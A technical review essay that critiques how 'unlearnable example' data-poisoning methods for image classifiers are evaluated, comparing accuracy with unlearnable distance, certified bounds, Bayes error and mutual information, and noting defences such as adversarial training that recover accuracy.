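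Unlike seeds in that experiment, the choice of checkpoint or learning rate can make a real difference. On adversarial poison, peak accuracy is nearly 50 points higher than final accuracy, far more than chance could explain. But when several checkpoints have nearly equal accuracy, picking the best one biases the result slightly upward, and the bias grows with the number of checkpoints compared.

Selecting the learner's checkpoint or learning rate by test accuracy biases the result toward making the poison look weaker, while selecting the poison's settings this way has the opposite effect. Wang and colleagues compared several augmentation strengths before choosing 0.6 for AUE on CIFAR-10, and they mention no separate validation images. Their main results report the same SimCLR accuracy, 52.4%, as the comparison shows at that strength. The bias is probably small in this case, because accuracy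 fell by more than 30 points between the weakest strength and the chosen one.

The simplest remedy is to choose settings on one half of the test images and report accuracy on the other half. This leaves 5,000 images for reporting, which raises the sampling error at 43% accuracy from 0.5 to 0.7 points.

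## Whether low accuracy shows that data is unlearnable

Papers that call a poisoned dataset unlearnable usually infer this from test scores. Written out in steps, the argument is:

1. Every tested learner scored near chance on clean test images.
2. The tested learners represent the learners that the data will meet.
3. Classification accuracy captures the uses of the data that matter.
4. Therefore, the data is unlearnable.

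The conclusion that data is unlearnable covers all learners and all uses of the data, so one success refutes it, while each failure makes it only somewhat more likely. The accuracy scores are enough to support a narrower claim about the tested networks and training recipes.

### What a near-chance score leaves open

Test accuracy measures the performance of one particular set of weights, and a small change to those weights can alter it greatly. In *Provably Unlearnable Data Examples*, Wang, Xue and colleagues (2024) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 images with class-wise error-minimising poison, and it reached 11.89% accuracy. They then fine-tuned it on 10,000 clean images while keeping the weights within a fixed distance of their poisoned values. Accuracy rose to 78.55%, and a distance of 1.0 was enough for most of the recovery. That distance is a typical change of about 0.0003 in each of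 the network's 11 million weights.

A network that scores near chance can therefore be very close to a useful one. This does not show that the poisoned images taught the network anything, because 10,000 clean images are enough to train a fair classifier from random weights. Running the same restricted fine-tuning from random weights would show how much the poisoned training contributed. The retrained last layers are better evidence, because they reached almost 70% accuracy on a network trained on adversarial poison.

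### Whether the tested learners are representative

Contrastive learners, pretrained encoders and simple defences have all learned well from poisoned data that keeps an ordinary supervised network near chance accuracy. The tests can also misrepresent the situation of the data owner, who often controls only one class, such as photos of their own face. Zhu and colleagues tested this case by poisoning only one class. The last two columns of the table give accuracy on clean test images of the poisoned class.

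| Poison | All of CIFAR-10 poisoned | One CIFAR-10 class | One CIFAR-100 class |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.45% | 95.9% | 88% |
| Error-minimising | 24.17% | 2.2% | 8% |
| Adversarial | 11.21% | 0.2% | 3% |
| Neural tangent | 23.11% | 4.0% | 26% |
| Autoregressive | 17.41% | 0.7% | 90% |
| Game unlearnable examples | 12.04% | 0.3% | 86% |
| MI-UE | 9.95% | 0.0% | 1% |

Autoregressive poison and game unlearnable examples work very well on one CIFAR-10 class but have no measurable effect on one CIFAR-100 class. The CIFAR-100 class has only 100 test images, so each score has a sampling error of a few points, which is far too small to explain the difference. Nobody could have predicted this difference from the CIFAR-10 scores. Poisoning one person's photos in a dataset of many people is closer to the CIFAR-100 case.

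### Uses other than classification

Ye and colleagues used Taskonomy, a dataset of indoor photographs labelled for many tasks, to test other uses of poisoned images. They trained one network with a shared ResNet encoder for 100 epochs on four tasks: recognising the type of scene, marking keypoints, estimating the distance to each point, and dividing the image into regions. The poisons included error-minimising, one-pixel and autoregressive types.

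None of the poisons clearly lowered performance on any of the tasks. Ye and colleagues present the scores in figures instead of a table and describe the changes as close to those from random noise. This makes sense for distance estimation, because a distance map has a different value at every pixel. A poison can provide a shortcut to one label per image, but to predict a whole map the network has to use the content of the picture.

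It is more surprising that scene recognition survived, because the poisons target classification. The other three tasks may have forced the shared encoder to learn features that the scene classifier could use. The poisons could also have been weak on these photographs from the start. Training a network only to recognise scenes, on the same poisoned images, would help distinguish these explanations.

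Ye and colleagues also made error-minimising poison for specific tasks and for pairs of tasks. The poison had little effect whether the two tasks were similar (recognising objects and scenes) or different (recognising scenes and predicting shading). They conclude that conflict between tasks is not the only reason the poison failed, and suggest that the perturbations may be more fragile than the image content.

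The experiment is good evidence that a poison made for classification won't necessarily block other uses. The paper's abstract mentions semantic segmentation, but the experiment is weaker evidence about that task because Taskonomy's 2D segmentation groups similar pixels without labeling objects. Poisons can also improve, and Zhu and colleagues cite one from 2025 that targets multi-task learning.

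### Sharpness-aware learnability and unlearnable distance

Ye and colleagues argue that a measure of unlearnability should describe how the network trains, not only how it scores afterwards. If small changes to the weights barely affect the training loss, then training has little to work with. They call their measure of this sensitivity *sharpness-aware learnability* (SAL). For the weights $\theta_l$ of layer $l$ at epoch $t$, it is

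$$\mathrm{SAL}(\theta_l,\epsilon,t)=\max_{\|v\|\le\epsilon}\big|\mathcal{L}(\theta_l+v;\mathcal{D}_{tr})-\mathcal{L}(\theta_l;\mathcal{D}_{tr})\big|$$

Here $\mathcal{D}_{tr}$ is the training set and $v$ is a change to the layer's weights, while the other layers stay fixed. In the experiments, $v$ has a length of at most 0.05, and a ten-step search looks for the change with the largest effect.

*Unlearnable distance* (UD) compares this sensitivity in a poisoned and a clean network. The procedure has four steps:

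1. Train a network on clean data and calculate SAL for every layer at each epoch.
2. Split each epoch's values into a high and a low cluster, and take the midpoint between the cluster centres. The average midpoint over all epochs is the threshold $\beta$.
3. Train the same architecture on the poisoned data, from the same starting weights, and calculate SAL again.
4. Count the parameters whose SAL is above $\beta$ in each network, and divide the poisoned network's average count by the clean network's.

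Writing $\lambda_t$ for the count at epoch $t$, and $T$ for the number of epochs, the result is

$$\mathrm{UD}=\frac{\frac{1}{T_{\text{poisoned}}}\sum_t \lambda_t^{\text{poisoned}}}{\frac{1}{T_{\text{clean}}}\sum_t \lambda_t^{\text{clean}}}$$

A distance near 0 means that few parameters remain learnable, and a distance of 1 means that as many are learnable as in clean training. On CIFAR-10, the clean network has an average of 3.32 learnable parameters per layer and the network trained on error-minimising poison has 0.62, so the distance is 0.62/3.32, or 0.187.

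### Where the distance disagrees with accuracy

Unlearnable distance and accuracy give very different pictures on ImageNet-100, where a clean network scores 69.13%.

| Poison | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 distance | ImageNet-100 accuracy | ImageNet-100 distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error-minimising | 26.52% | 0.187 | 1.20% | 0.011 |
| Robust error-minimising | 30.26% | 0.464 | 4.90% | 1.280 |
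| DC | 18.51% | 0.301 | 5.00% | 1.828 |
| Adversarial | 29.85% | 1.639 | 1.20% | 2.269 |
| Hand-designed separable patterns | 10.23% | 0.343 | 4.40% | 1.796 |
| One-pixel | 11.98% | 0.157 | 3.30% | 1.430 |

(DC generates its perturbations with an autoencoder.)

Models trained on any of the six poisons reach at most 5% accuracy on ImageNet-100, yet five of the poisons have a distance above 1, which would make them more learnable than clean data. Error-minimising and adversarial poison lead to the same accuracy, but error-minimising poison has the smallest distance of the six and adversarial poison has the largest.

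Ye and colleagues explain the adversarial result by saying that the network keeps learning, but in the wrong direction, so they don't count adversarial poison as truly unlearnable. The retrained last layers support this explanation, since networks trained on adversarial poison had more useful features than those trained on any other poison in that test.

Their explanation for the other four poisons is less convincing. They suggest that ImageNet-100's richer features make it harder for the network to learn useful ones from perturbed images. That could explain the low accuracy, but it should also leave the network with fewer learnable parameters, not more. They also take the disagreement between the metric and accuracy as further evidence that accuracy is an inadequate measure. But no result could count against the metric if agreement with accuracy supports it and disagreement is held against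 accuracy.

Defences are a more independent test, because a successful defence makes the data more learnable and should raise the distance. The next table combines Ye and colleagues' distances for error-minimising poison on CIFAR-10 with accuracies from Zhu and colleagues.

| Defence | Distance | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.187 | 24.17% |
| Cutout | 0.470 | 22.90% |
| Mixup | 0.386 | 27.22% |
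| JPEG or similar compression | 0.373 | 82.78% |
| UEraser | 0.127 | 91.41% |
| Adversarial training | 0.120 | 84.57% |

Cutout raises the distance most but does not improve accuracy, while UEraser and adversarial training lower the distance and restore most of the accuracy. The two groups used different copies of the poison and different recipes, but those differences are unlikely to explain such a complete mismatch between distance and accuracy.

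A low distance may partly reflect how quickly the network fits its training data. Once the training loss is close to zero, small changes to the weights barely affect the loss, whether the network relies on the poison or on the picture. One-pixel poison, which gives the network an especially simple shortcut, has the lowest distance on CIFAR-10.

The published comparison of architectures also appears to contain an error. By definition, the clean and poisoned networks must have the same architecture, but for adversarial and one-pixel poison, the distances for ResNet-50, SENet-18 and a vision transformer match the poisoned count divided by ResNet-18's clean count of 3.32. Dividing by each architecture's own clean count changes the distance for adversarial poison from 1.256 to 6.04 on ResNet-50 and from 0.584 to 1.69 on the vision transformer. So Ye and colleagues' conclusion that adversarial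 poison has a lower distance on more complex models doesn't hold.

### A certified bound around one network

A guarantee of unlearnability could replace the assumption that the tested learners are representative, but it can't cover every possible learning algorithm. It would fail for an algorithm that ignores the poisoned images and returns a network somebody else trained on clean ones.

Wang, Xue and colleagues restrict the weights that the learner ends up with. The data owner trains a surrogate network with weights $\hat\theta$ on the poisoned data, then adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every weight. Repeating this many times produces a spread of clean test accuracies. Let $h_q(\hat\theta)$ be the accuracy that a noisy copy stays at or below with probability $q$. The theorem concerns what happens if the centre of the noise moves by some $v$ of length at most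 $\eta$:

$$h_q(\hat\theta+v)\le h_{\bar q}(\hat\theta),\qquad \bar q=\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(q)+\eta/\sigma\big)$$

$\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. The right-hand side, called the *$(q,\eta)$-learnability*, depends only on noisy copies of the surrogate, so the owner can estimate it.

For example, take $q=0.9$, $\sigma=0.25$ and $\eta=0.3$. Then $\bar q$ is about 0.993, so the owner makes 1,000 noisy copies and takes one of the highest accuracies, which is 13.20% for the paper's own poison on CIFAR-10. The owner can then guarantee, with 99% confidence, that if the centre moves by at most 0.3, a randomly drawn network has at least a 90% chance of scoring no more than 13.20% on the test images.

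The procedure abstains when $\bar q$ is too close to 1 for 1,000 copies to give a reliable estimate. At these settings, $\eta$ can't be much more than 1.3 times $\sigma$. More noise allows a larger radius, but too much noise ruins the copies and makes the bound less informative.

The paper's *provably unlearnable examples* are error-minimising poison crafted against many noisy copies of the source network. The experiments use only class-wise perturbations because training with sample-wise ones did not converge well.

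### What the certificate covers

The certificate covers random draws of weights, not every network within a distance $\eta$ of the surrogate. A learner's training doesn't draw weights at random, so the 90% probability doesn't automatically apply to the network it produces.

To argue that the guarantee applies in practice, Wang, Xue and colleagues trained ten ResNet-18 networks on their poison and compared the weights. Corresponding weights differed with a standard deviation of only 0.01, well within the range that the noise covers. However, this argument considers each weight separately. Across 11 million weights, noise of 0.25 puts a typical random draw at a distance of about 830 from the surrogate, while differences of 0.01 put two trained networks only about 33 apart. If the surrogate is similar to these networks, they are far closer to it than random draws are, so we can infer little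 about them from a guarantee about typical draws.

Ordinary training on the poisoned data gives near-chance accuracy of 10.62%, but other methods do much better. Fine-tuning on 10,000 clean images raises accuracy to 72.37%. Adversarial training reaches 85.03% without any clean images, compared with 84.97% when the data is clean, so the poison has no effect on adversarial training. These results don't contradict the theorem, because the certificate places no limit on networks outside the certified set.

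Wang, Xue and colleagues add a constant to some of their published certificates to allow for differences in the surrogates' starting accuracy. The adjusted values show how much accuracy can rise from that starting point, but they are not bounds on accuracy itself. The table gives the certificates without this constant for CIFAR-10 with $\eta=0.3$, using surrogates trained after the poisons were finished.

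| Poison | Published value | Bound without adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Provably unlearnable examples | 13.20% | 13.20% |
| One-pixel | 13.38% | 13.66% |
| Error-minimising, class-wise | 13.43% | 12.49% |

Without the adjustment, ordinary error-minimising poison has the lowest bound of the three.

### Bayes error

The *Bayes error* of a distribution is the error rate of the best possible classifier on it:

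$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[1-\max_c p(y=c\mid x)\big]$$

If 80% of images with certain features are cats and 20% are dogs, the best guess is "cat", and it's wrong 20% of the time. Zhang and colleagues design their poison to raise this error rate.

They can't calculate it exactly from a finite dataset, so they estimate each image's class probabilities by a vote of all the other images, giving more weight to those that are more similar. For photographs, they measure similarity between features from a ResNet-18 encoder. They then move each image in small steps that raise the estimated error, and clip the changes to 8/255. On CIFAR-10, the estimated error rises from 0.0565 to 0.2453.

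The theorem states that the estimated Bayes error of the perturbed data is no lower than that of the original data if the steps are small enough, but it sets no minimum for the increase. A corollary extends this to datasets in which some images stay clean, but it covers only the clean images that the owner includes in the calculation.

The proof has a gap because it relies on a result for functions whose gradient changes smoothly. The estimate contains a maximum over classes, so its gradient can jump when two classes are tied, and a step across such a point could lower the estimate. This matters little in practice because the owner can recalculate the estimate and keep the best version.

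A more serious problem is that the Bayes error of the poisoned data limits accuracy only on other data poisoned the same way, while the usual test uses clean images. Suppose someone randomly flips 20% of the labels in a two-class dataset. No classifier can predict these noisy labels with less than 20% error, but a learner with enough data can still find the correct rule and classify clean examples perfectly. Conversely, a poison that identifies the label perfectly gives a Bayes error of zero, but a network that relies on it may fail on every clean image.

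The estimate also depends on the encoder. Features that overlap in one ResNet-18 may be easy for another network to separate. Zhang and colleagues prove that the estimate approaches the true value as the dataset grows. However, their error term contains $1/(\sqrt{n}\,\sigma^{d/2})$, where $n$ is the number of images, $\sigma$ is the width of the similarity function and $d$ is the number of features. With 50,000 images, 512 features and a width of 0.5, this is about $5\times10^{74}$, so the result provides no useful guarantee at that scale.

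Even if the estimate did limit clean accuracy, a Bayes error of 24.5% would still allow 75.5%. The 28.12% accuracy that Zhang and colleagues measured after poisoning the whole training set is therefore an empirical result and doesn't follow from the theorem. The same is true of the harm their poison did in the half-clean experiment. Adversarial training on the fully poisoned data reached 74.5% accuracy.

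### Mutual information

Zhu and colleagues support their mutual-information account, published in March 2026, with a theorem that relates a network's error on clean data to its error on poisoned data:

$$R_{\text{clean}}\le R_{\text{poisoned}}-4I(Z,Z')+4H(Y)+\tfrac12 d(Z,Z')$$

Here $I(Z,Z')$ is the mutual information between the clean features $Z$ and the poisoned features $Z'$, $H(Y)$ is the entropy of the labels, and $d$ measures how different the two sets of features are. The proof assumes that the clean features of each class follow a Gaussian distribution and that the poison adds a Gaussian shift.

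The theorem gives an upper limit on clean error. Lower mutual information raises this limit, so the network's error can be higher but doesn't have to be. The limit is also very loose. With ten equally common classes, $4H(Y)$ is about 9.2, while an error rate can't exceed 1. The mutual information would have to be above about 2.05 for the limit to fall below 1.

Zhu and colleagues estimate *sliced* mutual information, a substitute for mutual information that is easier to calculate. They project the features onto 2,000 pairs of random directions and average the mutual information between the resulting single numbers. Their estimates for a ResNet-18 lie between 0.50 and 0.71, even for clean data. Because they measure a substitute, these values can't be used directly in the theorem, and the evidence for the explanation is experimental.

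Some of the experimental evidence is good. Three other estimators gave different values but similar trends, and deeper networks generally showed larger drops in both mutual information and accuracy. When Zhu and colleagues added a penalty on mutual information while crafting error-minimising poison, the estimate fell from 0.640 to 0.534 and accuracy fell from 24.17% to 15.62%. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, although the penalty may have changed other properties of the poison.

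But the same reduction in mutual information can go with very different losses of accuracy. The table compares each network with one trained the same way on clean data.

| Poison and training | Reduction in mutual information | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|
| Error-minimising, ordinary training | 0.072 | 70.3 points |
| Error-minimising, Cutout | 0.077 | 72.6 points |
| Error-minimising, adversarial training | 0.073 | 0.5 points |
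| MI-UE, compression | 0.073 | 1.4 points |

This may be partly because adversarial training changes how the network responds to any small perturbation. Even random noise lowers mutual information by 0.052 under adversarial training, compared with 0.038 under ordinary training. No single threshold can separate learnable from unlearnable data across training methods. The measure is more useful for comparing poisons under one method or for guiding the design of a new poison.

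### What the measures add and cost

Three of the four measures need clean images, which an outside learner may not have. Anyone with the poisoned images, their labels and an encoder can calculate the fourth, the Bayes error estimate. The measures also differ in how much computation they need.

| Measure | What it adds to accuracy | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Unlearnable distance | How sensitive the training loss is to the weights | A clean and a poisoned training run, with a ten-step search for every layer at each epoch |
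| Certified learnability | How accurate random variations of one network are | About 3 GPU hours on CIFAR-10, including the surrogate |
| Estimated Bayes error | How much the classes overlap in one encoder's features | Comparing about 1.25 billion pairs of images for CIFAR-10 |
| Mutual information | How closely clean and poisoned features are related | A trained network and 2,000 random projections |

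Unlearnable distance probably takes the most computation on small datasets. If every search step used the full training set, an 18-layer network would need at least 180 extra passes through the data per epoch. Ye and colleagues describe the analysis as time-consuming for multi-task models.

Wang, Xue and colleagues report that, on an older graphics card, training the surrogate for the certificate takes 2.16 GPU hours and testing the noisy copies takes about one more. For 100 ImageNet classes, testing the copies takes 26.4 hours. Crafting their poison together with a surrogate takes about 40 hours on CIFAR-10.

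The Bayes error estimate is the only one of the four that doesn't require training a network on the poison. Its 1.25 billion comparisons are manageable once, but an owner who uses the estimate to craft a poison has to repeat or approximate them at every step. Estimating mutual information takes little extra compute if the researcher has already trained a network to measure accuracy, and it can help explain a low score.

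A researcher with a limited budget would usually learn more by trying another training method. Retraining the last layer on 5,000 clean images takes little computing time and directly tests whether the network has useful features. Adversarial training takes more, but it reached 85% accuracy with the poison that had a certified bound of about 13%.
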